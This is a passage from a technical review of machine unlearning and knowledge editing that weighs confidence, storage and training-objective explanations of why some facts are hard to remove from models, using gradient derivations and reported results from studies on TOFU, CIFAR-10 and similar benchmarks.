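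Confidence also takes much less compute to calculate than memorization, so researchers use it as a substitute. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists average confidence, maximum confidence and entropy among the standard proxies for memorization. A study that sorts examples by one of these proxies cannot distinguish between the confidence view and the storage view.

### Entanglement with retained knowledge

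The other factor that Zhao and colleagues studied is how much the forget and retain sets overlap inside the model. They took the activations $\phi$ in the classifier's last layer before the output and calculated

$$ES = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}(\phi_j-\mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left((\mu_R-\mu)^2 + (\mu_S-\mu)^2\right)}$$

Here $R$ is the retain set, $S$ is the forget set, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are their average activations, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data. The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centers are. A high score means the sets overlap, so an update aimed at one is likely to affect the other.

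Every method did worse on more entangled forget sets, but memorization explains part of the decline. On CIFAR-10, even leaving the model unchanged, which cannot cause collateral damage, scored 0.944 with low entanglement and 0.759 with high entanglement. The score fell because the retrained classifier got only 77 percent of the highly entangled forget images right, compared with 95 percent of the others. The forget sets' average memorization score also rose with entanglement, from 0.08 to 0.39.

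The relabeling methods give cleaner evidence. The score for random relabeling fell from 0.767 to 0.443, even though these methods do better on memorized images and the extra memorization should have helped them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label on one image also changes how the model labels neighboring images in the retain set.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) later manipulated entanglement directly in language models. It used six models with 254 million parameters, all trained on English Wikipedia, with knowledge of biology separated from other knowledge to a different degree in each. At the same level of forgetting, two unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to retained knowledge in the most disentangled model as in the most entangled one. With a third method, the damage was lower by a factor of only 1.3. Because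 the data and the methods stayed fixed, this is better causal evidence than a comparison of different forget sets. It concerns collateral damage, though, and the six models may also have differed in how confident they were about biology.

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, compared different kinds of data at the same level of repetition. They trained a 220-million-parameter translation model on English and German sentence pairs, and added sets of 512 examples, each included 1, 10 or 100 times. Some sets contained ordinary sentence pairs and others random ten-character strings. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one set at a time.

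The random strings took more steps to unlearn than the ordinary sentences, but removing them hardly affected translation. Unlearning the ordinary sentences lowered translation quality. These differences appeared even when the model had seen both kinds of data equally often, so repetition alone can't explain difficulty. Unlearning ordinary sentences also made the model forget similar sentences from its training data, but hardly affected similar sentences it had never seen. Which kind of data was harder to unlearn depends on whether difficulty is measured by steps or by damage.

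The same study found that memorization correlated weakly with "difficulty" for sentences the model had seen once, and strongly for those it had seen 100 times. Baluta and colleagues define difficulty as the loss of a reference model that never trained on the sentence, which measures how surprising the sentence is. The correlation therefore doesn't show that memorized sentences are harder to unlearn.

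The stronger correlation also follows largely from the definitions. Baluta and colleagues define memorization as the sentence's log-probability in the trained model minus that in the reference model, which equals the reference model's loss minus the trained model's loss. After 100 repetitions, the trained model's loss is probably close to zero for every sentence, which makes memorization and "difficulty" nearly the same number. When the researchers unlearned the sentences, the more surprising ones gave a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality.

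Entanglement can also help predict what will leak after unlearning. Shah and colleagues measured it from networks of entities instead of activations, and trained a logistic regression to predict before unlearning whether a model would later answer a prompt correctly or make something up. On held-out data, its AUC, the chance that it ranks a positive case above a negative one, reached 0.834. But the direction of the relationship changed with the unlearning method, so knowing how a fact is connected isn't enough to tell whether it will survive unlearning.

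### Predicting difficulty from circuits

Cheng and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict how hard an answer is to unlearn from a language model's internals. They used circuits, which are the sets of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular output. Their score, circuit-guided unlearning difficulty, compares the circuit behind an answer with the circuits behind answers that proved easy or hard to unlearn.

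To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much the output would change if they replaced the signal along each connection, for example with zero. Testing every connection separately would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the effects by combining gradients from several points between the normal input and an altered one. Using several points matters most for confident answers, because a probability close to 1 hardly responds to small changes, and a single gradient could make an important connection look irrelevant.

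The score takes four steps to calculate:

1. Run a simple unlearning method and search for a small group of examples that have a high loss afterward (easy to unlearn) and another group that still have a low loss (hard to unlearn). Repeat this with five random seeds and keep the examples that appear every time.
2. Return to the original model and find the circuits for these two groups. These are the easy and hard reference circuits.
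3. Find the circuit for each example to be scored, and measure its similarity to the easy reference ($s_E$) and to the hard reference ($s_H$).
4. Combine the two similarities into a score between 0 (easy) and 1 (hard):

$$CUD = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy reference and 0.6 to the hard one gets 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33.

Cheng and colleagues used the scores to select easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. They ran four unlearning methods with unchanged settings on these sets and on TOFU's default forget set. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO is the suppression objective that SimNPO is based on. UNDIAL trains the model toward an adjusted version of its own output distribution. The table shows how well each method removed the answers,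 on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Easy set | Default set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

On average, the hard sets scored 14.1 points below the default and the easy sets 3.3 points above it. The same approach worked on language models that recommend products, where hard sets scored about 20 points below the default.

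Circuits for hard examples made more use of late layers and direct connections to the output, but circuits for easy examples used them too. For example, one connection from the tenth layer to the output appeared in 36 percent of the hard circuits and 20 percent of the easy ones.

Cheng and colleagues did not compare their score with the simplest alternative, the loss or output probability of each answer before unlearning. Confidence could explain much of the result. The reference examples are those with the highest or lowest loss after unlearning, not those whose loss changed most or least, and an answer that starts with a very low loss is more likely to end with one. The hard reference circuit may therefore largely be the circuit of confident answers. Connections that lead straight to the output also help set its probability, so one might expect them to differ between confident and less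 confident answers. The paper also gives only one score before unlearning, 22.0, without separating the easy and hard sets, so the hard sets may have started lower.

The method also risks circularity, because it runs unlearning to find which examples are hard to unlearn, then predicts that examples with similar circuits will be hard too. Some success is almost guaranteed with GradDiff, which also supplied the reference examples. The best evidence against this concern is that the hard set lowered the other three methods' scores by 10 to 18 points, although none of them had helped select the reference examples. The ranking was also fairly stable when Cheng and colleagues used UNDIAL's loss to select the reference examples, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of scores. Different similarity measures gave drops of 10.6 to 14.1 points, and the scores had almost no correlation with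 text length (−0.02).

These checks suggest that some examples are harder to unlearn whichever method is used. They do not show that the circuit is the reason, because high confidence could also make an answer hard to unlearn with all four methods. Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing the circuit score against a probability-based measure when they compared it with the method described earlier, which disturbs the weights and measures how much an example's probability changes. The two difficulty scores had a correlation of −0.27, so they differ on which examples are hard, but the comparison did not test which one predicts unlearning better. Adding each answer's initial log-odds to the prediction would show whether the circuit score contributes anything beyond confidence.

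### Grokked models

Some models fit their training data long before they do well on new data, then improve sharply after much more training. Several studies have linked this delayed improvement, called grokking, to simpler and more modular internal structure. If repeated reinforcement makes knowledge hard to remove, unlearning should be harder in a grokked model, because it has trained on every example many more times.

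Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, found the opposite. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and saved each one at its best point before grokking and again after grokking, typically around step 500,000. They then tried to make the classifiers unlearn some of the images in two of the ten classes. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet, a common type of image network, when they removed 15 percent of the images in those classes. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set.

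| | Before grokking | After grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, before unlearning | 86.3% | 100% |
| Forget set, after SCRUB | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| Retain set, after SCRUB | 78.5% | 89.7% |
| New images, after SCRUB | 73.1% | 81.9% |
| Forget set, after gradient ascent | 75.6% | 70.9% |
| Retain set, after gradient ascent | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| New images, after gradient ascent | 69.7% | 80.4% |

The grokked network classified every forget image correctly before unlearning, yet afterward it got more of them wrong and was more accurate on everything else. The grokked version ended with lower accuracy on the forget set in 15 of 16 comparisons across two kinds of network, several unlearning methods and two sizes of forget set, though some of the differences were tiny. Unlearning could also be faster. With one method, a smaller network needed 5 to 8 steps after grokking, compared with 15 to 20 before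 it. This advantage almost disappeared when Liang and Li removed half the images in the two classes.

Liang and Li traced the improvement to reduced entanglement. They compared the directions in which the forget set and the retain set would change the weights. When the cosine similarity of these directions is close to 1, almost any update aimed at the forget set would also affect the retain set. In the ResNet, the similarity fell from 0.999 before grokking to 0.426 after it. In the smaller network, it fell from 0.990 to 0.521.

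This is a counterexample to the claim that more reinforcement always makes knowledge harder to remove. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about output confidence, because Liang and Li compared whole networks rather than high- and low-confidence answers within one network, and they measured accuracy instead of probability. The ResNet's forget accuracy of 79.5 percent after SCRUB is close to its accuracy on new images. A network retrained without the forgotten images would probably score about the same, since it would still learn from other images in those classes. The result is therefore good evidence of easier unlearning if the goal is to match retraining, but weak evidence if the goal is to make the network fail on the forgotten images. The smaller network's forget accuracy fell to 3.7 percent after SCRUB, but its accuracy on new images also fell, from 65 to 28 percent.

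Before the ResNet grokked, further training made its forget images harder to unlearn, as the confidence view would predict. The trend reversed only when the network reorganized.

Liang and Li looked for a similar effect in Phi-1.5, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on TOFU for 100 epochs. The model as a whole did not grok, so they compared individual examples. They called an example "locally grokked" if its loss fell by less than about 0.01 after epoch 20, and ungrokked if it fell by more than 0.5. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, extraction strength, a measure of how easily the text can still be recovered, was 0.344 for the locally grokked examples and 0.518 for the ungrokked ones. The locally grokked examples were easier to unlearn with all six methods and all four forget-set sizes.

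A loss that has stopped falling usually means that the model learned the example early, so this result resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that images the classifier learned early were easier to unlearn. Neither study shows what happens when examples differ in final confidence. Liang and Li list the same initial extraction strength for both groups, to three decimal places, for every size of forget set. Such close agreement is unlikely for different groups of examples, so the figures may not describe the groups separately. If they do, this is a rare comparison of equally accessible facts.

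Overfitting, where a model fits particular examples without generalizing, may be useful when the aim is to remove those examples. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) split an image network into two parts. They trained one on the retain set so that small changes to its weights would barely affect the loss, and trained the other to overfit the forget set. This separation reduces interference between the two sets, and the method's advantage was largest on highly memorized images. Like the grokking results, this suggests that how closely a model fits an example matters less than whether that fit is separate from the rest of what the model has learned.

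### Editing circuits that are rich in knowledge

Knowledge editing also tests the storage view, since some methods target the components that retrieve a fact. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, asked whether the parts of a model that hold the most knowledge are also the hardest to edit. For a given task, they identified which half of the parameters in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, mattered most and set the other half to zero, leaving a working circuit. They also kept only the half that mattered less, which they call the complement. They then fine-tuned each half on 198 false statements, including the claim that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog.

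After editing, the median probability of the new answer was about 0.0004 in the circuit and 0.99 in the complement when each held half the parameters. When the circuit held only 5 percent of the parameters, the figures were 0.00009 and 0.91. Part of that second gap may exist because such a small circuit has far fewer parameters to adjust. But size cannot explain the gap between equal halves, and randomly chosen halves were about equally easy to edit. Circuits for the grammar task of matching words such as "this" and "these" to the right nouns were also hard to edit.

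Before editing, the circuits also gave the true answers a higher probability than their complements did, so the confidence view and the storage view predict the same result. But the intact GPT-2 gave the true answers at least as high a probability as any circuit did, and it was the easiest to edit. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between confidence and resistance to editing, because the intact model had all its parameters available for editing and none of its connections cut.

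## The view that the training objective creates the link

In its first steps, gradient ascent, the simplest suppression objective, barely changes the probability of an answer that starts at 0.999. Supporters of this view attribute this to the loss function. Some losses produce almost no gradient when a model is nearly certain, so a confident answer can seem hard to remove even if it rarely appeared in training and little else in the model depends on it. If this explanation is right, changing the loss should weaken or reverse the link between confidence and difficulty for the same model and facts.

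### How hard each loss pushes

Training changes a model's weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The weights affect the loss through the logits, so the gradient for each logit shows how hard a loss pushes on each answer. Take an old answer that is one token long and has probability $p$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of any other token $i$. Gradient ascent minimizes $\log p$, and its gradients are

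$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_{\text{old}}} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_i} = -p_i$$

When unlearning minimizes the log-probability of the old answer, each gradient step lowers that answer's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability, and raises each rival's logit in proportion to the rival's probability $p_i$. The downward push is 0.6 for an answer with probability 0.4 and only 0.001 for one with probability 0.999.

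A replacement objective usually minimizes cross-entropy toward a new answer, which is $-\log p_{\text{new}}$. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial (-\log p_{\text{new}})}{\partial z_{\text{old}}} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial (-\log p_{\text{new}})}{\partial z_{\text{new}}} = -(1-p_{\text{new}})$$

Now the push on the old answer is $p$, which is largest where the model is most certain.

Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, derives this contrast for ordinary language models and uses it to design an unlearning loss that doesn't require choosing a new answer. CE-U takes the model's own output distribution, removes the old answer, scales up the rest to sum to 1, and trains the model toward the result. The push on the old answer is again $p$. For every logit, CE-U's gradient is gradient ascent's multiplied by the odds, $p/(1-p)$, which are 999 when $p$ is 0.999. The experiments compare CE-U with other methods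 on TOFU's questions about invented authors but don't compare confident answers with hesitant ones, so they show that the loss works but not that it removes the link.

The pattern in the logits also seems to hold for the weights that real training adjusts, even though each weight affects many outputs at once. *ConfPO* (2025), a study of training on human preferences, measured the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the weights. More probable tokens had smaller gradients, and the correlation was strong.

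### An example with two answers

Suppose a model has only two possible answers and training adjusts their logits directly, in small steps with a learning rate of 1. Let $m$ be the log-odds of the old answer. Suppression lowers one logit by $1-p$ and raises the other by the same amount, so $m$ falls at a rate of $2(1-p)$. Under replacement it falls at a rate of $2p$. The time needed to bring the old answer down to even odds is then

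$$T_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{m + e^m - 1}{2}, \qquad T_{\text{replace}} = \frac{m + 1 - e^{-m}}{2}$$

The table also gives the time needed to reduce the old answer to 0.01.

| Starting probability | To 0.5, suppression | To 0.5, replacement | To 0.01, suppression | To 0.01, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 2.8 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.999 | 502 | 4.0 | 505 | 55 |

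An answer that starts at a probability of 0.999 takes about a hundred times as long to fall to 0.5 as one that starts at 0.9 under suppression, but less than three times as long under replacement. Replacement slows down once the old answer is unlikely, because its gradient is then small, and getting from 0.5 to 0.01 takes 51 units of time whatever the starting point. An answer that starts at 0.9 therefore reaches 0.01 much sooner under suppression. Which loss looks better depends on the threshold for success, but starting confidence matters much less under replacement at either threshold.

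The two-answer example is only an illustration, and common optimizers weaken the effect it shows. Adam, which most of these studies use in some form, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the steps would be about the same if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. The time to reach even odds in the example would then grow roughly in proportion to the log-odds, and an answer starting at a probability of 0.999 would take about three times as long as one starting at 0.9 under either loss. But Adam can't fully make up for a confident answer's small gradient in a mixed batch, because it rescales the gradients only after they are added. If one answer contributes 0.001 and another 0.6, the second still largely determines the direction of the step.

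### Where a replacement reaches the old answer

Replacement objectives often don't erase confident answers easily when the answers are longer than one token, although the example suggests they should. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trained Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5 to give substitute answers to TOFU questions. They then measured the extraction strength of the original answers, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer's beginning to complete the rest. Extraction strength should have fallen, but it rose for both models and all three sizes of forget set. With 5 percent of TOFU's fictitious authors in the forget set, it rose from 0.77 to 0.84 in Llama 2. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, used a different retain loss and found a decrease, but the method still removed less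 than almost all the others they tried.

This is probably because a replacement objective trains on the words of the new answer. Suppose the old answer is "The author was born in Seoul" and the new one is "I don't know". Training lowers the probability of starting with "The", but it never includes the words "The author was born in", so it doesn't directly lower the probability of "Seoul" after them. The push of $p$ applies only where the two texts diverge. CE-U avoids this problem because it trains on each token of the old answer.

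This would also explain why refusal training left biography completion above 98 percent in the small models that Krishnan and colleagues trained. Their OLMo-7B results are harder to reconcile with this view, because common facts were harder to remove from that model even with refusal training. This doesn't directly contradict the view, since frequency isn't the same as confidence, but it suggests that frequent facts are hard to remove for some reason besides the vanishing gradient of gradient ascent.

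### Two directions of KL divergence

The best evidence that a loss can stall on confident tokens comes from *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026). The paper studies masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the words on both sides of each blank. An earlier unlearning method trains these models to answer as if they had not seen the question. It hides the question from a frozen copy of the model and uses that copy's predictions as the training target, which Garber and Tirer call the anchor.

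The method measures the distance between the two distributions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which changes if one swaps them. Let $q$ be the model's distribution at one blank and $a$ the anchor's. The two versions are

$$\text{anchor-last: } KL(q\|a)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{a_k}, \qquad \text{anchor-first: } KL(a\|q)=\sum_k a_k\log\frac{a_k}{q_k}$$

Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so they have the same ideal solution. Their logit gradients are very different:

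$$\frac{\partial KL(q\|a)}{\partial z_k} = q_k\left(\log\frac{q_k}{a_k}-KL(q\|a)\right), \qquad \frac{\partial KL(a\|q)}{\partial z_k} = q_k-a_k$$

The anchor-first gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, so a memorized token that the anchor considers unlikely gets a push close to 1. With anchor-last, the two terms in the bracket cancel for a token whose probability is near 1, and every other token's gradient contains its own tiny probability as a factor. Garber and Tirer prove that if the memorized token has probability $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ no larger than one half, the absolute values of all the anchor-last gradients add up to at most

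$$C\,\varepsilon\log\frac{V}{\varepsilon}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ depends only on the anchor. The bound goes to zero as the model becomes certain.

The next table shows the push on the memorized token when the anchor spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens and the model spreads its remaining probability evenly too. The last two columns are from their calculations.

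| Token's probability | Gradient ascent | Anchor-last | Anchor-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.999 |

The anchor-last loss pushes harder on tokens with confidence below about 0.93 and more weakly on those above it, so it can be the better choice for moderately confident tokens but the worse one for near-certain tokens.

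Garber and Tirer then fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, on TOFU and had it unlearn a tenth of the dataset's authors. They ran both versions with the same settings and tracked the probability of the correct token at 7,211 positions in the forget set.

| Epoch | Anchor-last: mean | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Anchor-first: mean | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 92.2% | 77.2% | 0.960 | 92.2% | 77.2% |
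| 1 | 0.951 | 90.2% | 75.0% | 0.714 | 50.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 0.820 | 70.8% | 55.8% | 0.442 | 15.9% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.633 | 46.3% | 29.1% | 0.399 | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 0.552 | 35.5% | 18.8% | 0.366 | 8.5% | 0.9% |

Anchor-last had almost no effect in the first epoch, and after nine epochs more than a third of the tokens still had confidence above 0.9. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that the tokens below 0.9 averaged about 0.32 with anchor-last and 0.31 with anchor-first. If so, nearly all of the difference between the final means came from tokens that stayed above 0.9. Anchor-last stalled even though Garber and Tirer trained with a version of Adam.

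The theorem explains a slow start better than a permanent plateau. Garber and Tirer suggest that the model got stuck because the loss is not convex in the weights, so training can settle far from the ideal solution. Their standard setup also reduces the learning rate toward zero during training, which would flatten any curve near the end. The table gives shares instead of following individual tokens, so it doesn't directly show that the tokens still above 0.99 were the ones that started highest.

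Other results in the paper show that the push at the start doesn't determine the outcome. In the runs above, the anchor was given parts of the answer and could sometimes predict the rest. When Garber and Tirer withheld the whole answer from it, anchor-last also forgot well. Its overlap with the forgotten answers, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.113 to 0.032, close to the 0.030 for anchor-first. But the damage was much greater, with overlap on the retain set at 0.409 compared with 0.802. They also used ordinary cross-entropy to train the model to leave its answers empty. That should push hard on confident tokens, but the overlap with the forgotten answers was still 0.137. As with refusals, the new text probably gave the model little training in contexts that contained parts of the old answer.

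The gradient formulas hold for any model with a softmax output, but the stall may differ in size in ordinary models, which predict each token only from the text before it. Garber and Tirer had also trained LLaDA on the invented authors for 1,000 epochs, so near-certain tokens were unusually common. Their experiment compares two losses on the same facts, rather than facts that differ in confidence but match in frequency.

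### Giving confident tokens more weight

Negative preference optimization (NPO), a widely used suppression objective, adapts a method for training models on pairs of good and bad answers, but keeps only the bad half. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta+p_0^\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the current probability of the whole answer, $p_0$ is its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight changes. At the first step $p = p_0$, so the weight is 1 for every answer, whatever its initial probability. The weight then falls as the answer becomes less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes it as a limit on excessive updates.

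Wang and colleagues introduced weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's gradient by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Ordinary gradient ascent pushes a token's probability down with strength $1-p$, which is small for confident tokens. They were trying to correct a different fault, which is that this strength is close to 1 for tokens the model has already forgotten, so training keeps pushing those tokens down and damages the rest of the model.

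In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that NPO's fixed starting probability makes its penalty too weak for confident answers. Their criticism has merit once training is underway. With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose probability has dropped from 0.999 to 0.1 gets a weight of 0.18, while one that has dropped from 0.2 to 0.1 gets 0.67. CALIBURN replaces the starting probability with $1-p$, so the weight on a token rises with the model's current confidence in it. At $\beta = 1$ the weight is $p$, the same as in weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 1$.

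The gradient still vanishes under all of these weights as $p$ approaches 1, because each weight has an upper limit and multiplies a factor of $1-p$.

| Token's probability | Gradient ascent | Weighted, α = 1 | Weighted, α = 5 | Cross-entropy toward another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.059 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
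| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

Adam largely restores the overall scale of the push, so the main effect of weighting is to change how the push is divided among tokens. Under gradient ascent, a token with probability 0.1 gets 900 times the push of a token with probability 0.999. With $\alpha = 5$, a value Wang and colleagues used, the token at 0.999 instead gets about 110 times the push of the token at 0.1.

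Their Llama 2 7B results show the benefit. The table gives extraction strength after each method unlearned 5 percent of the TOFU authors, with an added loss to protect other answers.

| Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| NPO with a weight for each token | 0.02 | 0.50 |
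| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Gradient ascent erased the answers despite the vanishing gradient, but it also erased nearly everything else. Weighting mainly reduced this unintended damage, and Wang and colleagues say it works like early stopping. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) also notes that weighting each token separately works better than NPO's single weight for the whole answer.

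Another approach is to give confident examples their own training target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, sort an image classifier's forget set by confidence. They make the classifier less sure about the confident images by training it on a mixture of its old prediction and a uniform distribution. They train it to assign each uncertain image to the most similar other class. They argue that treating all images alike removes some too thoroughly and leaves traces of others. Their goal is to match a retrained model, so the classifier doesn't have to get the confident images wrong.

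### Where the freed probability goes

Successfully suppressing the old answer doesn't control what replaces it. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that if the other answers keep their relative proportions, removing an old answer with probability $p$ raises another answer's probability from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p)$. If the old answer had probability 0.9 and a synonym had 0.08, the synonym rises to 0.8, and the model still gives the forbidden information in other words. A test that checks only for the old wording would score this as a complete success.

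The gradient formula suggests that continued gradient ascent can make a model more confident in whichever answer is now most likely, because each step raises the logits of the other answers in proportion to their probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the target answer is already unlikely.

A loss can instead act on the margin between the old answer and its rivals. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) lowers the old answer's logit and raises the logits of a group of plausible rivals, which it reselects at each step. Such a loss need not weaken as the old answer's lead grows. But it raises the most likely rivals the most, and these could again include a synonym of the old answer.

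### A loss that ignores output probability

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, works on a model's internal activations. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\left\|h(x_F)-c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\left\|h(x_R)-h_0(x_R)\right\|^2$$

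Here $x_F$ and $x_R$ are texts from the forget set and the retain set, $h$ is the activation in a chosen layer, and $h_0$ is the activation in the original model. The first term pulls the activations for forget texts toward a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by a number $c$. The second term keeps the activations for retain texts near their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

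RMU's loss contains no output probability. The gradient of its first term with respect to an activation $h$ is $2(h-cu)$, where $cu$ is the target. Two answers whose activations are equally far from the target therefore produce gradients of the same size, even if the model gives one a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.999. If the objective alone created the link between confidence and difficulty, the link should disappear under RMU.

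Dang and colleagues found that the norm of the activations affects how well RMU works. The forget loss fails to converge when this norm exceeds $c$, the norm of the target, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers. Scaling $c$ to the norm of the activations made unlearning work in most layers. Confidence could still matter indirectly if answers the model is sure of tend to have activations with larger norms. Dang and colleagues also studied confidence as an outcome of unlearning. They argue that pushing activations toward a random vector makes the logits more random, so the model becomes less confident and gives wrong or meaningless answers.

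### Which tokens carry the fact

All these formulas apply to single tokens, and the most confident tokens in an answer are often the least informative. In "The author was born in Seoul", a model can predict "in" from grammar alone, but needs to know the fact to predict "Seoul". Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) built an unlearning method, *SHRED*, on this difference. They rank the tokens in each forget text by probability and treat the lower half as the ones to forget. At those positions, they train the model toward its own output distribution with the original token removed. At the other positions, they train it to keep its original predictions, which serves the same purpose as a retain set.

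The ranking is relative, so in a text that the model has memorized, "Seoul" may have a probability of 0.98 and still be among the least likely tokens. Hu and colleagues leave out the opening tokens of each text, which have low probabilities simply because too little context precedes them.

The SHRED experiments varied the share of tokens to forget from 10 to 100 percent. The best trade-off between forgetting and general ability came at 50 to 75 percent, and forgetting every token was clearly worse. A cross-entropy unlearning method without SHRED's token selection reduced the model's scores to zero on both the forget set, which contained the Harry Potter books, and the retain set. SHRED scored 0.52 on the retain set and 0.24 on the forget set, slightly below the 0.29 of a model retrained without the books. Pushing hard on near-certain tokens therefore helps forgetting but harms general ability,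 since many of these tokens belong to the language as a whole.

Yang, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after labeling every token in TOFU's answers as important or unimportant by hand. The important tokens tended to be less likely. Their method, SatImp, weights each token by $p^5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push on a token with probability 0.999 is about a thousand times weaker than under gradient ascent. SatImp worked about as well as weighted gradient ascent. When Llama 2 7B unlearned 1 percent of TOFU's authors, extraction strength was 0.058 on the forget set and 0.80 on the retain set with SatImp, compared with 0.055 and 0.76 with weighted gradient ascent. Giving near-certain tokens little weight evidently did little harm there. It would matter more where a name or date is near-certain, as can happen after heavy memorization.

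*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) makes the same argument: only a few tokens have gradients that help remove the fact, and the rest mainly interfere with other knowledge. But low probability is an imperfect guide to which tokens help. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that early tokens dominate SimNPO's gradient on flattering responses. This may be partly because opening words are often hard to predict, and a push of $1-p$ is larger for unlikely tokens. The model drops its flattering preamble but leaves the substance intact. Yang skipped the first answer token when training with CE-U, at first because of a programming error, and found that this improved the results.

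This makes the average over a whole answer a poor measure for testing whether confidence predicts difficulty. Suppose two tokens in a 20-token answer carry the fact, and the other 18 each have a probability of 0.999. Lowering the probability of each key token from 0.99 to 0.5 only lowers the geometric mean from 0.998 to 0.93.

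## Old answer or new answer: which probability predicts an edit's success

An edit that replaces "Paris" with "Lyon" can fail because "Paris" is too firmly held or because "Lyon" is too improbable. Studies often confuse these causes, since the edited model keeps answering "Paris" in both cases. The three views imply different answers about which probability matters. If strongly held knowledge is harder to change, confidence in the old answer should predict failure even among edits whose new answers are equally plausible. If the training objective creates the link, confidence in the old answer should matter little here, because most editing methods use replacement objectives, which produce strong updates even when the model is confident in the old answer. On the storage view, neither probability should improve the prediction much once we know where the model stores the fact and what else depends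 on it.

### Splitting the distance

To succeed, an edit has to close the margin between the old answer and the new one. Let the old answer have probability $p$, and let the new answer have a share $s$ of the remaining $1-p$. The new answer's probability is then $s(1-p)$, and the margin is

$$\log p - \log p_{\text{new}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{1}{s}$$

The first term on the right is the old answer's log-odds. The second term is larger when the new answer is less likely relative to the other alternatives. The table applies this formula to "Paris" and to the novelist's name, which has a probability of 0.4, replacing each with either a sensible alternative or the word "Tuesday".

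| Edit | Old answer | Share of the rest | Old answer's log-odds | Implausibility of new answer | Margin to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris → Lyon | 0.999 | 1 in 10 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Paris → Tuesday | 0.999 | 1 in a million | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Novelist → another novelist | 0.4 | 1 in 10 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Novelist → Tuesday | 0.4 | 1 in a million | −0.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

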